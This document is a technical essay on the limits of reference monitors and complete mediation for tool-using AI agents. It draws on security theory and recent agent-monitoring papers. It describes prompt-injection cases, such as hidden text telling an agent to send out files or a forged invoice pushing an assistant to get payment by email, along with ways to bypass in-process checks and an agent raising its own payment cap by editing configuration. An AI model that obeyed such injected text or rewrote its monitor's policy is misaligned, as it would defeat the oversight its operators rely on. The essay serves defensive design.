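# Limits of Complete Mediation for AI Agents Whose Actions Have Open-Ended Effects

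## What complete mediation promises

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every access to a protected resource, such as a file, bank account or network connection, must first pass a check. The check compares each request with a policy that separates permitted from forbidden behaviour. The principle dates from the 1970s, when people with different levels of clearance began to share computers. Designers of AI agents have recently returned to it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it send messages, change files or spend money. A designer who cannot predict which tool calls the model will make can still check each call before it runs.

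An agent can pass every check and still do harm, because code, configuration changes and emails take effect later, through people and programs that the checks do not cover. How much protection remains depends on what complete mediation originally guaranteed, which was narrower than the word "complete" suggests.

### The reference monitor

Access control determines which users and programs may use which resources. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, represents it as a table borrowed from a paper that Graham and Denning had published the same year. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or program that makes requests. Each column is an object, such as a file, a device or another program. Each cell lists whether the subject may read, write to or execute the object.

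The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to work on one machine at the same time. Its existing defence was to keep outsiders away from the computer and clear everyone inside to the highest level of secrecy the machine held. Anderson's panel instead assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. Keeping outsiders away does not stop such a user, so the control has to apply to each reference a running program makes to data or to other programs. Anderson used the term "reference monitor" for the idea of checking all those references against a list of authorised ones. He required any mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

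The first requirement, that the check be tamper-proof, needs little defence. The second is that the check always runs. Anderson pointed out that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small. The third, that the check be small enough to analyse completely, supports the other two, because without a complete analysis nobody can know that the check works correctly or always runs.

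Anderson then applied this standard to a commercial system of the day, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of it ran in a state where the machine suspended the memory check. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and security testers had already broken into it several times.

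Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its usual name and wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who knows which users may enter. They noted that the rule also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

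Complete mediation is only one of the three properties Anderson requires of a reference monitor. A mechanism that checks every access still doesn't qualify if it is easy to disable or too large to verify.

Complete mediation has had mixed success in practice. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege (giving each program only the permissions its job needs) had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes Anderson's three properties almost word for word, in the entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. But the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines all omit that entry, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without a reference monitor.

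Every monitor's guarantee depends on a set of components that must work, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the policy. "Trusted" means that everyone depends on these parts, whether or not anyone has shown that they deserve it. Components outside the base can be buggy or hostile without breaking the policy, but a fault inside it can break the whole policy, so designers try to keep it small. The base also depends on conditions that no monitor supplies. Anderson listed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware.

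### An agent and its monitor

The language model in an agent can affect files or bank accounts only through the text it produces. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that give a tool's name and arguments. Surrounding software reads each request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Many agents now use a common format for these requests, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024.

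A company assistant of this kind might be allowed to pay suppliers' invoices up to a total of 1,000 euros a day, write code to the company's repository, edit a deployment configuration (the file that determines how the company's software runs) and send email. Its monitor sits between the model and the tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes the sequence as propose, decide, execute. Suppose the model proposes a payment of 400 euros. A separate program, with no language model in it, decides whether to allow it. If the assistant has already paid *s* euros that day, the program allows a further payment of *x* euros when *s* + *x* ≤ 1,000 and denies it otherwise. A third component contacts the bank only after the program allows the payment.

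The program that decides whether to allow an action has to be out of the agent's reach. Many safety checks are libraries that run inside the same process as the agent, and *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes three ways to bypass them. Code running in that process can skip the call to the library, overwrite the library's checking function with one that approves everything, or change the verdict from "not allowed" to "allowed" before anything reads it. All three work even if the library has no bugs, because the agent's code and the library have the same privileges. A check inside the agent's own process therefore fails Anderson's first requirement.

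Agents need such a boundary partly because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a researcher asks an agent to summarise several papers. One of them contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them out before finishing the summary. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text in a single stream. Labels that mark a passage as a system instruction offer no protection, because an attacker can type them too. Training can make a model follow injected text less often, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it cannot guarantee that the model never will, because the model's input contains no unforgeable record of where each passage came from.

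The monitor is attractive because it does not have to recognise an attack to stop it. If a forged invoice contains hidden text demanding an immediate payment of 5,000 euros, the cap blocks the payment, however persuasive the text is. But the same example shows why it becomes harder to meet Saltzer and Schroeder's condition that the source of every request be identified. The company's monitor can establish that a request came from the assistant, but not whether an employee or whoever wrote a PDF prompted it.

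### Finding every path

All of this assumes that every route to the bank, the repository and the mail server runs through the monitor. Someone has to find those routes, and they are easy to miss.

Son, an independent researcher, built a monitor into the fully privileged core of an experimental operating system (its kernel). Agents run in a sandbox above the kernel and were supposed to reach the rest of the system only through a short list of kernel functions. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, counted 15 such functions and supported the claim of complete mediation with a test. Son listed 123 paths by which an agent could reach the system, put a counter in the monitor, and confirmed that each path advanced the counter exactly once.

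A July revision withdrew the claim that the monitor mediated 100% of paths. A new measurement found 59 paths, and only 43 went through the monitor. The other 16 included six system calls that reach real resources: `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Going by their names, these store and retrieve data and send and receive messages, which is most of what an agent would need to carry a secret out of the system. Son now limits the claim to the listed functions and the MCP tools, and has scheduled a fix for the rest.

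The first test went wrong because it took its 123 paths, function by function, from the definition of the sandbox's own interface, so it could not find a route outside that interface. It confirmed only that the known paths were guarded. For the company assistant, the equivalent mistake would be forgetting to monitor an older payment interface that still accepts the assistant's credentials.

This is one prototype by one author, and it gives no idea how common such gaps are in commercial products. Still, the difficulty is a general one. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement: to show that a system meets it, one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Attempted break-ins do not settle the matter either. Anderson wrote of the "tiger teams" that tried to penetrate commercial systems, including some with added security controls,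 that a failed attempt would leave the security of the system simply unknown. (At the time, no known team had failed.)

Larger programs are harder to search, and Son's kernel now has about 286,000 lines of code. That is close to the figure Anderson thought disqualifying in GCOS III, and a line of a modern programming language usually compiles to several machine instructions. The monitor is a small part of the kernel but shares its privileges, and Son accepts that a successful attack on the kernel would compromise the monitor directly. The sandbox also depends on a compiler to translate the agents' code correctly, and researchers have found bugs in that compiler that allowed code to escape. The trusted computing base is therefore much larger than the program that makes the decisions.

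### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose the company has made no such mistake, and its monitor enforces the payment cap perfectly. One morning the assistant pays two invoices, for 600 and 350 euros. It then proposes to pay a third, for 700, and the monitor denies the call. The assistant emails a colleague in the accounts department, attaches the invoice and writes that payment is due. The monitor permits email, so the message goes out. The colleague logs in to the bank and pays the 700 euros.

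The company has now paid 1,650 euros on a day when the cap was 1,000, and the monitor has made no error. The total through the payment tool was 950, and the denied call never ran.

There may be nothing wrong. The colleague has authority to make payments, and the company may have set the cap so that a person would look at anything beyond it. But the invoice may also be a forgery, with hidden instructions for the assistant to pursue payment by email if the tool refused. In that case, the company has lost 700 euros through an email, which the cap did not cover. In both cases, the monitor handles the same calls in the same order, allowing two payments, denying a third, and allowing one email.

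Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. They assume that the decision procedure is deterministic, that every call goes through it, and that no language model takes part in the decision. Under these assumptions, no sequence of model outputs, even one shaped by an attacker, can cause an action that the procedure denies or that is not on its fixed list of actions. The result follows almost directly from the premises, and complete mediation is one of them, so the theorem cannot help show that a system has complete mediation. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the actions the procedure allows. It takes the policy as given, so the procedure enforces a cap set at the wrong figure as strictly as a sensible one.

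Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit and distinguish authorization security from overall safety. Authorization security means blocking actions that the user or the context does not permit. Overall safety means preventing all harmful outcomes, including those caused by authorized actions. Their architecture aims at authorization security, and they note that under it a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. They consider such enforcement necessary for authorization security and one of several layers for overall safety.

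In the third invoice example, authorization security held throughout. Whether overall safety held depends on whether the invoice was genuine and on what the colleague did with the email, a downstream effect outside the assistant's tools. The company could forbid the assistant to write to anyone about an invoice it had failed to pay. That would block a forged request, but it would also stop the assistant from passing on genuine bills, which is presumably one reason the company gave it email.

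In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had already distinguished between controlling the release of information and controlling what the receiver does with it. Most of the protection schemes they surveyed set conditions for releasing information to a program. Another kind, which they called "putting strings on information", would keep some control after release. Their example was a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems that could do this were rare and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

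## Actions, effects and the people and programs in between

The cap didn't stop the third invoice because the colleague paid it, not the assistant. To say where a monitor's protection stops, it helps to have separate terms for what the agent does, what changes immediately, and what other people and programs do afterwards.

An action is an event that the monitor observes and can stop before it happens, such as a tool call with its arguments. Its direct effect is the change it makes immediately, such as a new file on a disk or a message in a mailbox. A downstream effect is a later change that happens because a person or program acts on what the action left behind. An artefact is something the agent produces that others will later run, load or read, and a recipient is any person or program that acts on it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "code" broadly, for programs,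 scripts, tests and configuration files, and describes how agents create, keep and share them. "Artefact" covers all of these as well as ordinary prose, since a person can act on an email much as a computer acts on a script.

### Four permitted actions

The company assistant's four permitted actions differ a good deal in what happens after them, but a program that only has to allow or deny each action treats them alike.

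| Action | What the monitor observes | Direct effect | Who acts next | When harm would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payee, amount, the day's total so far | Money leaves the account | Usually nobody | Within days, on the bank statement |
| Source file | File name and full text | New text in the repository | A reviewer, the build system, whoever runs the program | When the faulty part first runs, perhaps months later |
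| Configuration change | Old and new settings | New text in a file | The program that deploys the company's software | At the next deployment, or later under unusual conditions |
| Email | Address and text | A message in a mailbox | The reader | After the reader acts, if anyone notices |

The payment is the easiest case, because its direct effect is what the company wants to limit. It still needs a convention, because software at the bank moves the money and one could therefore call the bank a recipient. It seems more useful to count the transfer as a direct effect, since a transfer is what the payment tool is supposed to make. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, explicitly assumes that the application declares each tool's effects and that tools perform only those. Under this convention, only the declared effects count as direct.

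A tool that writes files is specified only to store text. The monitor can read every line of a new program as it is written, but the program has not yet run. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) notes that "the agent's writes outlive its session." Editors and version-control tools may later execute those files outside the agent's sandbox.

A configuration change can take effect without anyone deciding to run it, because the deployment program reads the file the next time it starts. The effect may also depend on more than the text of the change. A deployment can be configured to read several files, and *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) concerns cases in which someone approves one file and another then changes. The deployment then behaves differently even though the approved file is the same.

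An email's recipient is a person who has their own permissions and may know things the assistant doesn't. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's doubtful effects until a further check decides on them. The monitor can stage changes to stored data and stall messages to outside parties, but it does not hold the agent's replies to its own user. The paper treats any harm from those replies as out of scope.

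The timing of checks also involves a trade-off. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing defences by when they decide whether an effect may become lasting or visible to outsiders. Early checks can prevent damage, while later checks can cover more of the agent's behaviour but may come too late to stop anything irreversible. Of the assistant's four actions, the payment is the only one the monitor can check early with most of the relevant facts available.

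### Four routes to harm

Harm can occur despite a monitor if an action escapes its check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) interprets the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example. No outside attacker directed the agents involved, which the AI company OpenAI was running in sandboxes that restricted their direct network connections. But the agents could reach a shared service for fetching software packages, and that service could send requests to the internet on their behalf.

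The policy may also be wrong. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and that following a correct rule can still lead to a bad result. Suppose the company's monitor looks up each supplier's account number in a directory before it allows a payment. If a thief has altered the directory, the monitor will approve a transfer to the thief.

Harmless actions may also combine into a harmful result. For example, a company's AI assistant might be allowed to tell any supplier when the company needs a delivery. One date reveals little, but someone who collects forty can reconstruct the production plan.

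Finally, a recipient may turn an artefact into a harmful act, as the colleague did if the third invoice was a forgery.

The rest of the discussion covers combinations and recipients, which are harder problems than escaped actions and wrong policies. The remedy for an escaped action is to find the unguarded path, and the remedy for a wrong policy is to correct the rule. Both remedies are clear in principle, even if they are laborious.

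When harm comes through a recipient, the policy can reasonably be called wrong only if some rule about the actions the monitor observes would block the harm and still let the useful work through. If such a rule exists, the company should adopt it. Showing that a ban on the email would have prevented the harm is not enough, because the ban might also block useful work. No suitable rule existed for the third invoice, since a genuine bill and a forged one could lead to identical calls. This can change as the monitor gets more information. If it could compare invoices with purchase orders, it could catch many forgeries, and failing to do so would then be a fault in the policy.

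### What memory adds

A monitor that remembers earlier actions, as the one enforcing the payment cap does, can stop many harmful combinations.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure and each separate disclosure was permitted. Without a guard, an agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose left 20 failures in 60 runs, which is statistically no different from having no guard. A guard that added up the agent's disclosures and refused any past the limit left no failures, and it blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. Whether such failures can go unnoticed depends on the guard, but how often they occur also depends on the agent, since a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the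 limit.

Policies that need memory seem fairly common. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,361 policies they found, 16% depended on the order of events or on where data came from. A typical one is "run the full test suite before committing" (recording a change in the project's history). About four in five projects had at least one such policy.

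Remembering a single run isn't always enough to detect a violation. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant may tell others which slots in a calendar are free, but the reasons for the busy ones must not influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, identical except that the busy slot is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Each run by itself complies with the rule, and only comparing them shows that the hidden reason changed the offer. A monitor that examines one run at a time therefore cannot catch any violation of this kind without also raising false alarms.

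A monitor can't determine from a log of the assistant's actions how a recipient will use what the assistant produces. Suppose the assistant writes a script that deletes customer records more than a year old, and the monitor has a perfect log of everything the assistant has done. An engineer might later run the script on a test copy of the database, or somebody might run it on the live database and destroy records that the company had to keep. When the assistant writes the file, the log is the same in both cases, so any verdict the monitor computes from it must also be the same. The monitor may therefore block a useful script or allow a dangerous one. A longer log would help the company reconstruct events afterwards, but preventing the deletion would require some check on the person or program that runs the script.

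*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) accepts the finding that checking each action separately does not amount to checking the whole, and adds a practical example. In a setting where several agents competed, a monitor that tracked delegated permissions missed harm done through an authorised action.

### The confused deputy

Both problems predate language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, kept statistics about its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler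 had permission to write there, and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

The check ran and gave the answer the rules required. The user only gave the billing file's name to a program that had the necessary permission, and never tried to open the file.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own special permission. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The colleague who pays the third invoice is in a similar position, using the company's authority to make a payment that the assistant requested. The assistant itself becomes a confused deputy when it follows instructions hidden in a document.

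The code that wrote the compiler's debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the operators later gave the compiler the extra permission. So the harm an artefact can do depends on what its recipient is allowed to do, and that can change after the artefact has passed its check.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file has no token for that file. In the invoice example, the assistant's email would have to carry the assistant's remaining allowance, 50 euros that day, and the colleague could spend only that amount. Capabilities work well between programs, but in an office this limit would defeat the purpose of asking the colleague, whose job includes approving payments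 that the assistant may not make.

Recent measurements show the limits of a capability-like scheme. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an external reference monitor that checked an agent's deletions against a token stating which files it could delete. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted no file outside the token's scope. The checks are deterministic, and the paper presents this result only as confirmation that they work as designed. In 42 further trials that treated the agent as a deputy, it deleted files inside the scope in 31. Those deletions were within the agent's permissions, so the checks gave no basis for blocking them.

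### Thompson's compiler

The damage in Hardy's story was immediate, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a case in which it appears much later and in a different program. Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration, so Thompson added another, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling and installing this version once, Thompson could delete the changes from the source. The clean source code would still produce a corrupted compiler, which would produce a corrupted login program.

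A monitor watching Thompson would have recorded edits to a source file, a compilation, an installation and another edit, all normal work for someone who maintains a compiler. The harm comes when somebody else compiles the login program and an intruder uses the password.

Thompson's attack suggests that reading artefacts more carefully would not be enough for a monitor. The source code of the login program is clean, and by the end of the attack so is the source code of the compiler. The fault is in the installed compiler, which is the recipient of both. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code.

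Thompson's case was a demonstration, but a developer's blog post, wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016), lists similar infections since then, involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015. It also links to work on a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a suspect compiler with the help of an independent one and compares the results. This can expose a corrupted compiler, but someone has to suspect the compiler that receives the artefact as well as the artefact itself.

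### Choosing a level

Designers also have to choose the level at which the monitor checks actions. It can check business operations, such as "pay this supplier 400 euros", or system calls. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection.

A monitor of business operations can easily enforce the payment cap, because the amount is one of the operation's arguments. At the level of system calls, the same payment is a connection to the bank and some encrypted data, so 400 euros looks much like 4,000. But if the assistant is also allowed to run scripts, a monitor of business operations might record only that it ran one, while a monitor of system calls would record every file the script opened.

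Computer scientists call this mismatch the semantic gap, and they have studied it closely in virtual machines. A hypervisor, which is software that runs complete operating systems as its guests, is an attractive place for a monitor because it is relatively small and outside the guests' control. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, the hypervisor Xen had half a million lines of code and 24 reported vulnerabilities over about eight years, while the Linux kernel had 12 million lines and 903 vulnerabilities.

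Security policies refer to files and running programs, but a hypervisor has direct access only to memory and hardware. To list the programs running in a guest, the monitor has to find the right region of memory, know how that version of the guest arranges its records, and decode the raw bytes. It also has to assume that the list is complete, and a malicious guest can hide a running program elsewhere in memory. Jain and colleagues found that all existing solutions to the semantic gap assumed a well-behaved guest, even though designers usually put the monitor in the hypervisor because they could not trust the guest.

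An agent can be controlled through its system calls or its tool calls. *AgenticOS* (2026) notes that system calls are neutral individually but extremely powerful in combination, so one can tell little about a program's purpose from a list of its permitted calls. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), an agent cannot bypass a sandbox, but sandboxes take no account of its intent. Guardrails on tool calls consider intent, but a tool can get around them. The paper proposes using both. A check of the agent's intent produces a list of allowed system calls, which the kernel enforces once the tool starts.

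*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a deployment where the agent's permission rules and sandbox were not enough, even together. A research group uses a coding agent on fluid simulation software. The compiler has to read certain confidential files that the agent must not read. But the agent starts the compiler, both run under the same user account, and opening a file looks the same in either case. Roy listed fifteen routes by which the agent could obtain the contents and found that neither the permission rules nor the sandbox covered five of them. One of the five was the compiler itself, which can print a file instead of compiling it. Roy worked most of this out from documentation and saw only two of the fifteen routes refused in practice. The group could write its full rule only in the agent's plain-language instructions, which do not enforce it.

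Zheng and colleagues prepared 114 examples of coding agents breaking a rule to measure how much monitoring at a lower level helps. Their monitor, which works inside the kernel, detected 77% of the violations, while three alternatives that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The alternatives missed almost all of the violations behind harmless-looking commands.

This approach requires translating rules into system events. Only about a quarter of the rules that a system could observe were complete as written. The rest required knowledge of the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to translate the rules, and overly broad translations caused nearly all the false alarms. Translated rules can also miss actions they should cover. For example, a rule that names the version-control program git does not match a different program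 that does the same job.

Moving the monitor from tool calls down to system calls brings some recipients into view. When the monitor checks only tool calls, a script the assistant wrote earlier is a kind of recipient. The script becomes an ordinary source of actions when the monitor checks system calls on the same machine. A colleague with a bank login or a customer who installs the company's software stays out of view at both levels.

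### Files that the monitor itself reads

Configuration changes that alter the limits the monitor enforces need separate treatment. Suppose the deployment configuration that the assistant may edit also contains the payment cap. The assistant changes the cap from 1,000 to 10,000, the monitor permits the edit as an ordinary configuration change, and the third invoice goes through without the colleague's help.

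This violates Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check, although it resembles harm through a recipient, with the monitor as the recipient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts both the policy and the program that enforces it as part of the trusted computing base, so an agent that can write the policy can rewrite part of its own monitor.

Designers know which files the monitor reads, so they can fix this by forbidding the agent to write to those files. Nobody has to predict what a later reader will do. The monitor by Zheng and colleagues takes this approach. A privileged program loads the main policy before the agent starts, and the agent may later add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken any it inherits.

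The same protection has to cover indirect ways of changing the policy. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) showed that a guarantee can hold for every decision and still fail over a whole run if a party trusted only to answer permission requests can also change the rules for later ones. They derived a condition for safe updates. If a system keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it can safely accept a change only when everything the checks denied before is still denied afterwards. If it does keep a record, it can also let each party withdraw restrictions that were provably its own. The condition would affect few existing plugins, since only two of the 2,227 that Fei and colleagues collected from marketplaces sent policy updates at all.

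The repair can still be done wrong. A rule that protects a file by name can fail if the agent can reach the file by another name, and *Takedown* (2025) found that all but one of the coding agents it examined mishandled links leading out of the project's folder. The list of protected files must also include any file that controls which version of the monitor runs or whether payments pass through it.

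The company's simplest option is to split the deployment configuration into two files and keep the cap and the monitor's settings in one that the assistant cannot write. The other file would still control the company's software, and the assistant needs access to it to do its job. Commey's design requires a person's approval before an agent writes certain files that other tools will later execute or use as instructions, so that person must judge what those tools will do.

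## Policies a monitor can enforce

The company's monitor can limit the assistant's own payments to 1,000 euros a day, but it cannot limit the whole company's payments to that amount if a colleague pays invoices that the assistant sends by email. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which policies a monitor can enforce, and their results apply to both limits.

### Traces and safety properties

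A trace is the sequence of actions in one run, σ = *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃… It can be infinite, because some services never shut down. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, and σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* actions. If the assistant pays 400 euros, sends an email and pays 500 euros, then "pay 400" and "pay 400, email" are both prefixes of the trace.

A policy divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones. Let *P* be the set of permitted traces. The policy is a safety property if every forbidden trace has a prefix that nothing afterwards can repair:

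for every σ ∉ *P* there is a finite *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ.

A finite trace that no continuation can repair is a bad prefix, and any other finite trace is a good prefix.

The payment cap is a safety property because once the assistant has paid 1,100 euros in a day, no later action reduces the total it has paid. "The assistant eventually answers every email" is not a safety property, because an answer could still arrive no matter how long an email has waited. The term describes only a rule's form, so a ban on emails containing the letter "q" is also a safety property, whether or not it prevents any harm.

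### Schneider's argument

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it just before a violation. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protection built into operating systems work this way. Such a monitor does not analyse the program's code in advance, so it can base its decisions only on the run so far. Schneider derived three restrictions from this.

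The monitor observes a single run, so its verdict can depend only on that run. It therefore cannot enforce policies that compare runs, such as noninterference, which requires that what an observer sees does not depend on a secret.

The monitor also has no information about what the program will do next. Suppose a run currently breaks the policy, but a later action would correct the violation. If the monitor waits for that action, the program may stop first and leave the violation in place. The monitor therefore has to reject the run immediately, which rules out every continuation, including those that would have satisfied the policy. It can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy forbids every continuation of a run that has already broken it.

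Finally, if an infinite run is forbidden, the monitor must be able to reject it after finitely many steps.

Together, these restrictions define a safety property. Every forbidden trace has a finite prefix that the monitor rejects, and the policy permits no continuation of that prefix. Monitors of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties.

Schneider pointed out that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because once a wait is too long, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But a monitor can only stop the program, and time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

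Two consequences of the argument matter for agents. First, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended policy, although it may stop runs that the intended policy permits, and in the extreme case it stops every run. Second, several such monitors can run together and enforce all their policies.

Schneider assumes complete mediation. One of the paper's examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The policy works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way a message can leave.

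### The payment cap, step by step

Schneider describes a monitor as an automaton, a machine that keeps some record of the past and updates it with each action. For the daily payment cap of 1,000 euros, the record is the total paid so far that day. If the assistant proposes payments of 400, 500 and 200 euros, the monitor allows the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to 1,100.

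| Proposed payment | Total if allowed | Verdict | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 500 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| 200 | 1,100 | Deny | 900 |

The counter stays at 900 after the denial because no money has moved. A later payment of 100 euros would still go through and bring the total to 1,000.

In Schneider's basic model, the monitor would have shut the assistant down at the third payment. The company's monitor instead refuses the call and lets the assistant continue. Schneider considered this variation and concluded that giving a monitor the option to notify a program of a refusal instead of stopping it does not let the monitor enforce more policies.

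### Withholding and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also hold actions back or add its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such monitors, which they called "edit automata". They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy almost any policy by blocking every action.

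An edit automaton gets its extra power by reporting to the program that an action has succeeded while holding the action back. When the sequence so far satisfies the policy, the automaton releases everything it has held. Databases do something similar when they make a group of changes visible only after the whole group has succeeded.

An edit automaton can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the rule that any run that takes an action must eventually include an audit. This rule is not a safety property because an audit could always come later. The automaton enforces it by holding every action until the audit occurs. If the audit never occurs, none of the held actions takes effect.

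Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every "renewal property" that permits the empty trace and for which a program can decide whether each finite trace is permitted. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some others, such as the audit rule. But some reasonable rules are not, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose a program obeys this rule but always opens a new file before closing the previous one. After the start, at least one file is always open, so the automaton could never release the actions it holds.

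Monitors that edit a run, for example by inserting actions, can interfere with each other, whereas Schneider's monitors, which only stop a program, combine without trouble. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two monitors for Android apps that play audio or video. When an app stops without cleaning up, one monitor inserts a command to release the media player and the other inserts a command to stop playback. Each works well alone, but if the release comes first, the stop command fails because the player is no longer available.

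For an AI agent, the more serious limitation is that the monitor must be able to pretend to carry out an action before deciding whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this is impossible. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the message was never sent. The reply comes from someone outside the monitor's control, who will answer only a real email.

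### Verdicts the monitor has to compute

Even for a safety property, the monitor has to compute its verdict before the action runs. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider examined this requirement by modelling untrusted programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They found that the class of policies in Schneider's earlier work, even after a refinement by Viswanathan, included some that no monitor can enforce, so it was only an upper bound on the policies monitors can enforce.

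To get the exact class, they kept only the policies that a program rewriter could also enforce. A program rewriter changes an untrusted program before it runs so that the program can no longer break the policy. Ligatti and colleagues use a simpler condition for monitors that can only stop a program. Some procedure must be able to decide, for every finite trace, whether the policy permits it. The payment cap meets this condition because the procedure only has to add up the payments and compare the total with the cap.

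Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish two easily confused reasons a mechanism can fail. It may lack the computing power to decide from what it observes, in which case a different mechanism might succeed. Or it may not observe the events that matter, and then no mechanism limited to the same events will do better. The forged invoice is a failure of observation, so a more powerful monitor limited to the assistant's calls would not help.

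### Deciding before an irreversible call

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory to agents that use tools. Ray's "gate" is a monitor that receives each proposed tool call and must allow it, block it or replace it with another before anything irreversible happens. Blocking a call has no outside effect, and the agent may propose something else. The gate may consult a fixed list of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a call, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes the answers are correct, and Ray deals with fallible answers separately, using statistics.

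Ray requires soundness and a strict form of transparency. Soundness means that the actions the gate lets through never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. Strict transparency means that if the proposed actions comply with the policy, the gate lets each one through unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it.

The theorem states that, for a policy that permits at least one trace, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes using the available predicates. What a gate can recognise depends on its memory. Ray's gates have a finite set of states, some stored values and counters. They can enforce a daily cap for each payee, for example, by keeping one counter per payee and day, provided a trusted clock supplies the date. If the gate can be any computer program, the condition is that some program using the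 same predicates can always decide whether a finite trace is good.

Half of the proof is a method for enforcing a safety property. The gate tracks the trace so far and blocks any call that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. This is sound because a run can violate a safety property only by reaching a bad prefix, and transparent because a compliant run never reaches one.

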